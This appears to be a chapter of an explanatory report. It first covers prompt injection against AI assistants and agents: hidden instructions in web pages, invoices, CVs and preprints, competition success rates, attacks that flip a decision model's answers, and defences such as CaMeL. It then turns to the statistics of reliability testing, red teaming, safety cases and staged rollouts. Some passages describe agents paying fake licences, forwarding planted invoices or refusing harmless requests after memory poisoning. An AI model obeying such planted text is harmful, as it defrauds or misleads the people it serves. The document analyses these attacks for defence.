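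A message like this is more dangerous than an ordinary phishing email because it appears inside the bank's own app and can mention the customer's real payments. The customer also did nothing careless to receive it.

The bank already had filters against prompt injection. They caught a crude attempt with high confidence but missed one whose description resembled ordinary payment details and gave little sign of bad intent when read alone.

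This was a controlled demonstration, and Blue41 reports no theft or harm to customers. A real thief would also have needed the customer to believe the false request and act on it. Blue41 and bunq discussed showing the model less text from strangers, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in the assistant's answers and watching for unusual output. They then checked together that bunq's changes had fixed the vulnerability, but Blue41's account doesn't say which changes bunq made.

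Showing the model less text probably takes the least work of the four. An assistant can add up a month's spending from dates and amounts without reading any descriptions. But it has to read the description to tell a customer what a payment was for.

### What attackers have tried so far

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported two groups of websites with text aimed at AI agents. One group posed as documentation for software tools. A programmer's agent looking for help would find a page claiming that the agent had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, according to Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen small sums to stay within the spending limits people set for their agents.

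Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and tested it with 26 language models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid, two of them versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. One model classified the fake as genuine when given it alongside other web pages, and another did so when given it alone. No model made this mistake when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

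Zscaler said its tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact", but it ran them in a laboratory, using real attack pages. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the amount the site asked for, so they were probably unrelated. Even a payment of the right size would not have proved that an agent made it, because the page also offered the licence to human programmers. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident-database summary labelled as AI-generated, nevertheless states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Anyone who estimates harm by counting such entries will count some attempts as thefts.

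Criminals have also targeted agents that handle email. On 22 October 2026 the email security company Sublime Security spotted fake invoices for about $88,000, addressed mostly to financial controllers. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, explains that each email also contained an invisible instruction telling any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the message, with its attachment, to what looked like the company's own accounts-payable address. The agent would not have had to pay anything itself, since an invoice looks more trustworthy when it arrives from a colleague's mailbox than from a stranger's. If there was no agent, the email could still deceive the controller.

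Sublime Security tried the emails on several models. Some ignored the hidden text, some repeated it in their summaries, and some recognised the trick and recommended reporting the message. Trent mentions no company that lost money.

*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reports that almost all the injections Sublime Security had seen in use tried to make AI security tools judge a malicious email harmless. Many injections contain no command. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* describes a scam email padded with text from a real newsletter, which may lead a filter to classify the whole message as harmless. The company's own detection caught that email. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* quotes a source who had found a few dozen similar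 emails in one week: "We did not see it work".

Hidden text in an email may be meant to fool an ordinary filter rather than a language model. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, found phishers breaking up suspicious words with invisible characters, a technique known from prompt injection, so that filters would miss them. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants.

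Job applicants use hidden text too. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding it in about 100,000 CVs a year, around a tenth of those it scanned with AI. That figure includes hidden lists of keywords as well as instructions to a model. Many applicants evidently think the trick is worth trying, but the figure doesn't measure how many got an interview because of it. Employers whose software rejects most CVs before a person reads them would also have difficulty finding out.

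Academic authors have tried the same thing on reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints, from 14 institutions in eight countries, containing hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI. That defence would be more convincing if the hidden text had asked for something harmless and easy to spot, such as an odd phrase in the review. A request for praise benefits the author whether or not anyone notices it. Nikkei's finding does not show that the hidden text got any paper accepted.

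Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. Darktrace sells protection against such attacks, so it had little reason to understate their number. But the true number could be higher, because a company that pays a false invoice may never learn that an agent forwarded it, and an employer has no reason to investigate a candidate who seemed strong on paper.

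### How often attacks succeed

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute to get AI agents to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models working as agents in 44 simulated jobs. A typical task was to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model broke every kind of rule at least once.

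Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Both rates are higher than 3.4%, probably because one session could contain several attempts. Indirect attacks were most successful at getting agents to take forbidden actions, succeeding 36.8% of the time.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models failed on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours when tested with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them when tested with ten attacks per behaviour.

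Gray Swan repeated the exercise with indirect attacks only. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. This time, an attack usually counted only if the agent also did not mention it in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

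These much lower rates can't be fairly compared with the 27.1% in the first competition, because the later competition counted attempts instead of sessions and also required participants to conceal the attack. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound because participants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess both.

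A low success rate per attempt doesn't protect a system if attackers can keep trying. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants kept finding attacks that worked. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

Developers' own reports show the same pattern. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document published with the model about its abilities and risks, gave results on a Gray Swan test made up of very strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded in 33.6% of cases when attackers had ten tries, and in 63.0% when they had a hundred. The model's failure rate is therefore 0.5%, 4.7% or 63%, depending on the strength of the attacks and the number of tries. Developers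 have since released stronger models, so these figures are a better guide to how the rate grows with repeated attempts than to the rate today.

Such results go out of date as attackers learn, so the competition is now held repeatedly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and another three-week contest, with prizes, against agents in software that companies deploy.

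### Models that return a decision and a probability

A typed decision model takes some content and a question, and returns an option from a fixed set, a level on a scale, or the probability that a statement is true. It does not write text or use tools. The best known is Jev, from TypeSafe AI. Services that use such models often act automatically when the model's confidence is above a threshold and send other cases to a person. In a banking example from TypeSafe, the service approves a transfer when confidence is above 0.9 and asks a person when it is below 0.5.

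An outsider who writes part of the content can try to make the model reach a wrong decision with high confidence, such as approving a fraudulent claim. The outsider can also try to lower the model's confidence in correct decisions, so that the service sends too many cases to its human reviewers.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, tested attacks on Jev using a set of 862 questions. A language model proposed changes to the content, and Jev's answers to each version guided the next round of changes. The researchers attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly, and removed versions in which the change had altered the right answer. The attacks flipped 46.3% of correct decisions. When the researchers repeated unaltered questions, only 0.17% of the answers were wrong.

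| Change to the content | Correct decisions flipped |
|---|---|
| Command to disregard the question and give a certain answer | 92.0% |
| Notice posing as a message from an administrator | 86.1% |
| Plausible but invalid argument | 77.2% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% |
| A third party's opinion or wish | 57.5% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% |
| Paraphrase of one sentence | 8.0% |

Jev was therefore fairly stable under rewording that kept the meaning, but a bad argument misled it nearly as easily as a command. In one example, a bank customer asked how many disposable cards she could create in a day. Jev correctly classified this as a question about limits, with a confidence of 1.00. After the researchers added a bad argument to the question, Jev classified it as one about her account balance, with a confidence of at least 0.96.

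Many of the attacks worked only after repeated tries. On a sample of cases, the attacking model's first version worked 13.1% of the time, and the full search raised this to 43.2%. Successful commands and arguments typically took 24 tries. An applicant can't submit the same insurance claim 24 times without attracting attention, but he can test versions on the public version of the model and then submit once. He might not need access to the same model, because attacks found with Jev flipped 34% to 52% of correct decisions on eight other models.

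One reservation is that most of the "correct" answers came from repeated runs of Jev itself. Three AI reviewers checked 591 of these without seeing Jev's answers and agreed with 98.8%, so errors in those answers could not explain a flip rate of 46%. Language models also did most of the checks on whether a change had altered the correct answer, which is harder to judge.

A confidence threshold reduces the harm much less than an operator might hope. The table shows what happens to 1,000 requests that Jev would normally answer correctly and confidently.

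| | No attack, threshold 0.8 | Attack, threshold 0.8 | Attack, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service acts, correctly | 994 | 449 | 347 |
| Service acts, wrongly | 0 | 138 | 30 |
| Case goes to a person | 6 | 413 | 623 |

Raising the threshold to 0.99 prevents most of the wrong actions, but human reviewers then have to handle more than 60% of the attacked cases. An operator who responds to an integrity attack this way helps anyone who wants to overload the reviewers.

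Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day and its staff review 200 of them. An outsider who submits 500 requests like those in the middle column adds about 207 reviews, which roughly doubles the workload, and still gets about 69 wrong decisions through. Hu and colleagues searched for wrong answers, so the extra reviews were only a side effect. Someone who set out to lower the model's confidence could probably cause more. A backlog of this kind mostly delays honest people, as with Michigan's 640,000 frozen claims in 2020.

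The researchers also tried an attack on Agentgateway, a working open-source program that sits between users and a language model. It can use Jev to screen requests, and it rejects any that score 2 or more for danger. A request for the model to drop its safety rules scored 2.5. When the researchers added an argument that the request was harmless, it scored about 1.8 and got through in all three trials. The argument contained no command, and a command might have raised the score.

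A decision model can also answer correctly while the system around it makes the wrong decision. In *DICE*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a pipeline in which other language models extract the facts, phrase the question for the decision model, Jev, and interpret its answer. They assumed that an attacker controlled one of these three components. An attacker who controlled the component that extracts the facts could change the expiry date on a lapsed permit, and Jev would correctly conclude from the altered date that the permit was valid. An attacker who controlled the phrasing of the question could ask Jev whether to refuse permission, while the software still treated "yes" as approval. An attacker who controlled the interpretation of the answer could reuse an approval Jev gave before the permit lapsed.

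These studies used only about a dozen synthetic cases each. Dong and colleagues do not show how an outsider would gain such control, but they suggest that prompt injection in the component that extracts facts could have similar effects. Vetting only the decision model would have found nothing wrong. Checks that compared each step with the original record, question and request stopped the attacks that Dong and colleagues tried, but the check on the extracted facts also rejected some valid cases.

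### What the defences gain and cost

**Training.** Developers can train a model on examples of prompt injection and reward it for ignoring them. Sizhe Chen and colleagues did this in *SecAlign* (2025) and cut the success rate of the attacks they tried to below 10%, with little loss of ability on ordinary tasks. Such results are limited because the defender chooses the attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero.

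General training doesn't seem to protect models against these attacks. Hu and colleagues compared two versions of an open decision model that were identical except that one had an extra stage of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. The attacks flipped 45.7% of correct decisions in both versions.

A filter scans text for signs of an injection before the model reads it. Removing invisible characters takes little computation and would have deleted the instruction in the fake invoices. Filters that look for commands work less well on text that contains none. Hu and colleagues ran a keyword filter over their invalid arguments, and it matched only 17. The rest still flipped 77.6% of decisions.

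In August 2025, Anthropic reported a larger gain from a set of safeguards on an assistant that controls a web browser. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the safeguards and 11.2% with them. The safeguards included limits on what the assistant could do as well as filters, so the drop can't be attributed to the filters alone.

Filters raise false alarms, and because injections are rare, the false alarms can far outnumber the real attacks. If one email in 10,000 contains an injection and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff will see about 100 innocent messages for each real attack, including some from people who write about AI for work.

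One way to protect an agent is to stop text written by outsiders from influencing which actions it takes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that does this. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. Another model, with no access to tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the items the plan calls for, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each item came from and blocks actions that break the operator's policies.

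CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. It also needs someone to write its policies. But its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so better-written attacks don't weaken it. The protection covers only the choice of actions. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the summary can still be false, and if the plan is to pay whatever sum the invoice states, the agent may pay a false invoice.

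An operator can also let an agent read strangers' text but restrict what it does next. In 2025, Meta proposed that an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted text, using private data, and changing things or sending messages. An agent that reads a company's mailbox already has the first two, so it would need approval before forwarding an invoice. That requirement would have stopped the October campaign, but companies want email agents largely so that people don't have to approve such routine steps.

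Whether a limit works depends on its details. Spending caps would not have stopped the $3 payments that Zscaler's agent made. Meta's rule would arguably have allowed bunq's assistant, which read strangers' text and private data and could do harm just by showing its own user an answer. A limit that applies only within a session can also fail to prevent harm in later ones. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a false rule in the long-term memory of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, and it kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions. They argue that defences at single points work poorly against attacks with several stages.

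### Whether training can solve the problem

Those who expect the problem to be solved within the model can point to how much models differ. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the weakest model was 17 times as likely to fail as the strongest, and the difference had little to do with general ability. This suggests that developers can make models more robust through deliberate work, which some have only recently begun. The way people read is another reason for optimism. A clerk who reads "approve this claim" in a claimant's letter does not take it for an order from her manager. A model might learn to keep track of who wrote what just as reliably. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to do this by teaching them to rank instructions by their source.

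Others think operators can only contain the problem. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely fixable in the way SQL injection is, because a language model doesn't firmly distinguish data from instructions. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* likewise calls it a risk to manage. The company sells products for managing it, but the competition results support the claim, since even the most robust model failed repeatedly. A bank with millions of customers can't rely on a safeguard that fails once in 200 attempts when each attempt costs two cents.

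The two sides partly disagree about what would count as a solution. A failure rate of one in a million might be good enough for an assistant that drafts replies for its owner to read, and training may well achieve that rate. But an agent that can move large sums can lose more in one failure than it has ever saved, so it makes sense to want a barrier that does not depend on the model's judgement.

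Even a model that never obeyed a stranger's command could still be misled by the kind of invalid argument that Hu and colleagues describe. A system that decides an insurance claim has to treat the claimant's account as evidence. Ranking instructions by source doesn't help, since the argument isn't an instruction, and keeping untrusted text separate doesn't help either, since the decision depends on that text. The model has to reason well enough to reject a bad argument, which human adjusters don't always do. Training can probably reduce this weakness a good deal. Until it does, an operator can give more weight to documents that the claimant did not write, such as a repair shop's invoice or an employer's record, provided someone has checked that they are genuine.

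## What testing can and cannot show about reliability

A language model that fails once in a million attempts might be safe enough for many jobs, but an operator would need to run about three million trials without a failure to show that a model was that reliable. The same arithmetic applies to a benefit calculator or a robotaxi. Exposing a bad system takes far fewer tests. Attackers make testing harder because they choose which cases the system sees.

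### What a clean run proves

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through one case correctly is 1 − p, and if the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no failures wants to know how high *p* could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest remaining value satisfies:

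(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 30,000 such trials, the limit falls to 0.01%. An agency that decides a million claims a year could pass the first test and still make nearly 10,000 mistakes a year, or pass the second and make nearly 100.

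This limit is an upper bound, not an estimate, since a system that passes 300 trials may be far more reliable than the test could show. Drug companies apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that doing so can make these effects look more common than they are.

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will face in use. Three hundred video frames of one stopped school bus are little more than one trial, and 300 claims from salaried workers show almost nothing about how a system treats casual workers. The tester also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If a tester would catch only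 half of all failures, 300 clean trials support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate.

Robotaxi data show how much the number of trials matters. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and no such crashes in three cities. For each of those cities, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the rate of these crashes.

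| City | Driverless miles | Upper limit, serious crashes per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars do better than people. The Atlanta record is just as clean, but human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of covering that distance without a serious crash.

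### Failures too rare to test for

Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries. In 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles Americans drove. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show convincingly that they match or beat that rate in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph.

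| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human one, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first figure again comes from the 3/n rule. The last figure gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them.

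Waymo's fleet now covers far more ground than 100 cars could. It probably passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but its published figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether anyone died in those miles. At its recent pace of about 16 million miles a month, Waymo would need nearly 60 years to drive 11 billion miles. Larger improvements take fewer miles to detect. By the RAND formula, a fleet with half the human death rate would need a little over a billion miles. Injuries are common enough that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% reduction. Waymo has driven more than that, but it did so while carrying passengers, so the evidence that might have justified releasing the cars wasn't available until after their release.

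*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers aircraft software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a single copy fail, or 114 years to see a failure among 10,000 copies. Fixing faults as they appear would also take too long. Using data from six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding just the last fault that had to be removed to reach this reliability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

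Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t₀* hours without failing. In their model, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because testers find the frequent faults first and each later fix removes a rarer one. In one command-and-control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

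Computers have since become fast enough to run much longer simulated tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged that their conclusion still held, because the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers can be trusted. They also denied having set a universal numerical limit, since what an operator can show depends on the system and the evidence available. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

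Many decision systems do not need to be as reliable as flight controls. A benefits agency that made one false accusation in every 10,000 would do far better than Michigan's or Australia's did. Carefully checking about 30,000 accusations and finding all of them correct would be enough to show an error rate that low.

### Ten checks would have exposed Michigan's system

If a share *p* of decisions are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* random checks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A small number of checks is therefore usually enough to find an error in a system that is often wrong.

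| Share of decisions that are wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 85% | 2 |
| 44% | 6 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

About 85% of the fraud findings that Michigan's computer made alone were wrong. Investigators checking ten of them at random would have found eight or nine errors on average, and the chance of finding none was 0.15^10, or about six in a billion. A single error would not have proved much, because every system makes some. Properly investigating each finding would have been slow, since it meant calling the claimant and getting wage records from the employer, but even a short-staffed agency could have handled ten.

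Michigan had an adequate way to test its system but did not use it. Australia's Department of Human Services tested income averaging before Robodebt began and went ahead even though the method had failed. Better statistics would not have helped either agency. Waymo's school-bus fault was harder to catch before release because it appeared only in an uncommon situation.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

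Ordinary test results are a poor guide to how a system will handle deliberate attacks. Suppose a program wrongly approves one insurance claim in a million, always because of the same odd combination of details. It has a 97% chance of passing all of 30,000 random trials. A fraudster who discovers the combination can put it in every claim he files, and the program will approve them all. The 3/n limit on the error rate would apply only to honest claims.

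Even without such a discovery, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts, each with a 1% chance | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

This is the same calculation as for random checks, with the attacker in the tester's place.

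Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can err in either direction. It overstates the danger when some targets are much harder than others. If attempts succeed 2% of the time against half of all systems and never against the other half, the average success rate is 1%, but 300 attempts on a randomly chosen system have only about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The Claude Opus 4.5 results described earlier fit this pattern, probably because some test cases were much harder to attack than the rest. One attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, from which the formula predicts 99% after 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%.

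The formula understates the danger when attackers learn from their failures. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failed attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 43% instead of about 10%. Attackers also share what works, so one person's tenth attempt may build on thousands by other people. An operator can limit the number of attempts, for example by closing accounts that send suspicious requests, but this limit helps less if attackers can practise on their own copy of the model.

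### Shared failures

An attacker gains more from a successful attack when many organisations use the same model. If 1,000 companies each have a system that fails on 1% of days, and the failures are unrelated, about ten systems fail on a typical day. If the companies all use one model that fails for everyone at once, all 1,000 systems fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The average is the same, but a reserve staff sized for ten failures could not handle 1,000. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because a test of one copy is evidence about all of them. Waymo's cars share software, so the company can combine the miles they drive as evidence, but one faulty release also affected about 3,000 of them.

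Shared weaknesses also undermine the practice of having a second model check the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts a formula from earlier research on software faults:

chance that an error escapes = (first model's error rate × checker's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when both models tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose the first model errs in 10% of cases and the checker misses 10% of errors. If the two were independent, 1% of cases would end in an undetected error. But suppose one case in ten is hard, and both rates are 55% on hard cases and 5% on the rest. Both rates still average 10%, but 3.25% of cases now end in an undetected error, more than three times as many.

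Recent experiments that Ghanem reviews suggest that such overlap is common:

- Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself.
- Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) collected 48 versions of one program, written by coding agents using 23 models. Many versions failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three versions still cut average failures from about 387 to 131.
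- Nogueira and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five solutions brought less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

A second model is therefore worth having, but an operator who multiplies the two error rates will greatly underestimate how many errors get past both models. A checker from another company may still miss many of the same errors, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by planting known errors and comparing how often the checker misses them with how often it misses the first model's own errors. In the example above, the checker would miss the first model's errors 3.25 times as often as the planted ones.

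People can share blind spots too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, people independently wrote 27 programs, which failed together more often than chance would predict. A fixed rule is more likely to fail on different cases than a language model does, though it catches only the errors its author thought of. Knight Capital could have used such a rule to compare the orders leaving its system with those coming in.

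### What adversarial testing adds

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail in the way an attacker would. This can find weaknesses that random test cases almost never reach, and a single success proves that a weakness exists. AI systems now do some of this work well. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted in real software. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task.

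A red team that finds nothing shows much less than a series of random tests with no failures. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the team's attempts are not a random sample of what later attackers will try. A clean report is more reassuring when the testers are better at finding weaknesses. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has one serious weakness. If the testers would find such a weakness 86% of the time, the rate in the DARPA contest, a clean report lowers the chance that it exists to about 12%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 41%.

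Few operators know that detection rate for their own testers. They can estimate it by planting flaws, although planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Testers also have a limited budget and a deadline, and an attacker may come back a year later with a better idea. Most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well in their designers' own tests.

### What an update does to old evidence

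A new version of a system may not behave like the one that passed the tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards. At Waymo's recent pace, a single release would need about 17 months to cover RAND's 275 million miles. A company that updates its cars more often than that will never cover that distance with any one version.

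Discarding all earlier evidence after an update would be too strict, since the update may leave most of the software unchanged. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, describes research that combines evidence from driving with the developer's prior confidence and allows for changes in the car or its use. Its author, who helped write a reply to the RAND report, says that strong claims remain hard to prove even with this method, and that people still claim great safety on far too little evidence.

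Operators can also run recorded cases through the old and new versions of a system and examine the cases where the decisions differ. This works well for benefit claims, because the record contains everything the system uses. It works less well for self-driving cars, because a recording cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to a different move. Attacks that succeeded against the old version are also worth repeating, but a new version can block all of them and still have weaknesses of its own.

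### The argument over safety cases

Since no single test can show that a system is safe, engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways often write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. They divide that claim into smaller ones, support each with test results, mathematical proofs, design features or operating records, and state their assumptions. Waymo says it uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and crash statistics to check that judgment afterwards.

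The main advantage of a safety case is that it makes gaps easier to see. A safety case for Robodebt would have needed claims that averaging gave the right debt and that it was lawful, and the government already held evidence against both. A safety case can also rely on limits that hold even when a model fails, such as an agent's lack of access to a payment system. Littlewood and Strigini favour this kind of reasoning from specific evidence over lists of good practice. In their 2011 article, they complain that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on how reliable they could assume a system was if its makers had followed the recommended practices.

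Combining evidence has limits, however. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Doubt also accumulates in long arguments. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Some engineers object to attaching any probabilities to design faults, because they think the numbers encourage self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it.

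The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod aircraft that killed 14 people found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was already safe. The officials who kept legal advice from Robodebt's reviewers could have left it out of a safety case just as easily. A safety case organises evidence without adding any, so it protects the public only if someone outside the project can inspect the underlying records, look for contrary evidence and refuse approval.

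## Limiting the damage: release, authority, human review and appeal

Testing can expose a bad system before release, but it can't rule out rare faults. Operators therefore have to limit the harm a fault can do before someone notices it and stops the system. They can do this by starting with a small release, limiting the system's powers and rehearsing how to switch it off. Governments often promise instead that a person will approve each decision, but the evidence that this works is mixed.

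### A threshold for starting

The benefits agency from the earlier example receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so only 15% of its flags are correct. Suppose the claims arrive over a year and investigators examine every flag before the agency accuses anyone. Careful investigators, who call the claimant and get wage records, clear 95% of the honest people flagged, while hurried investigators clear half. Both confirm 95% of the flagged frauds. The agency can also set the detector to flag fewer claims, which raises its specificity to 99.9% but lowers its sensitivity to 50%.

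| Detector | Investigators | Flags | Right accusations | Wrong accusations | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Hurried | 58,500 | 8,550 | 24,750 | 74% |
| Original | Careful | 58,500 | 8,550 | 2,475 | 22% |
| Strict | Hurried | 5,990 | 4,750 | 495 | 9% |
| Strict | Careful | 5,990 | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |

Only the strict detector in the last row has an error rate the agency could defend, although it misses more than half of the fraud. If a careful investigation takes six hours, the strict detector would keep about 22 people busy all year, compared with more than 200 for the original. If the agency keeps the original setting without hiring those people, its investigators will have to rush.

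The agency chooses the strict setting and begins with a shadow test, in which investigators work through the flagged cases but nobody sends an accusation. A second team, which can't see the investigators' conclusions, then reinvestigates 1,000 of the cases the investigators would have called fraud. The agency has decided beforehand to launch the system only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of accusations are wrong, which allows at most 12 mistakes in the 1,000. If the true error rate is 1%, the system has about a 79% chance of passing. An audit of 300 cases could allow only one mistake, and the same system would fail it four times in five.

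The test takes 11 weeks at about 92 would-be accusations a week. The second team also checks a random sample of unflagged claims to estimate how much fraud the detector misses.

A shadow test can't show how people will respond to the agency's letters. In Robodebt's pilot, far fewer people replied than the budget had assumed. Fraudsters also have no reason to adapt to a detector that isn't stopping them yet. The agency can learn how both groups react only by using the system, so it should start with few cases.

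### A weekly cap and a rule for stopping

In the first stage, the agency caps accusations at 40 a week. Investigators receive about 50 flags, drawn at random from the week's 115. Investigating only the highest-scoring flags would reveal little about how accurate the detector is on the lower-scoring flags that the agency plans to act on later. Each week the second team reinvestigates 20 of the accusations. The agency stops the detector if at least four of the last 100 audited accusations were wrong.

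| True share of accusations that are wrong | Wrong accusations a week, at the cap | Chance of a stop within one week | Chance of a stop within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 4 | 13% | 96% |
| 40% | 16 | 98% | over 99.9% |

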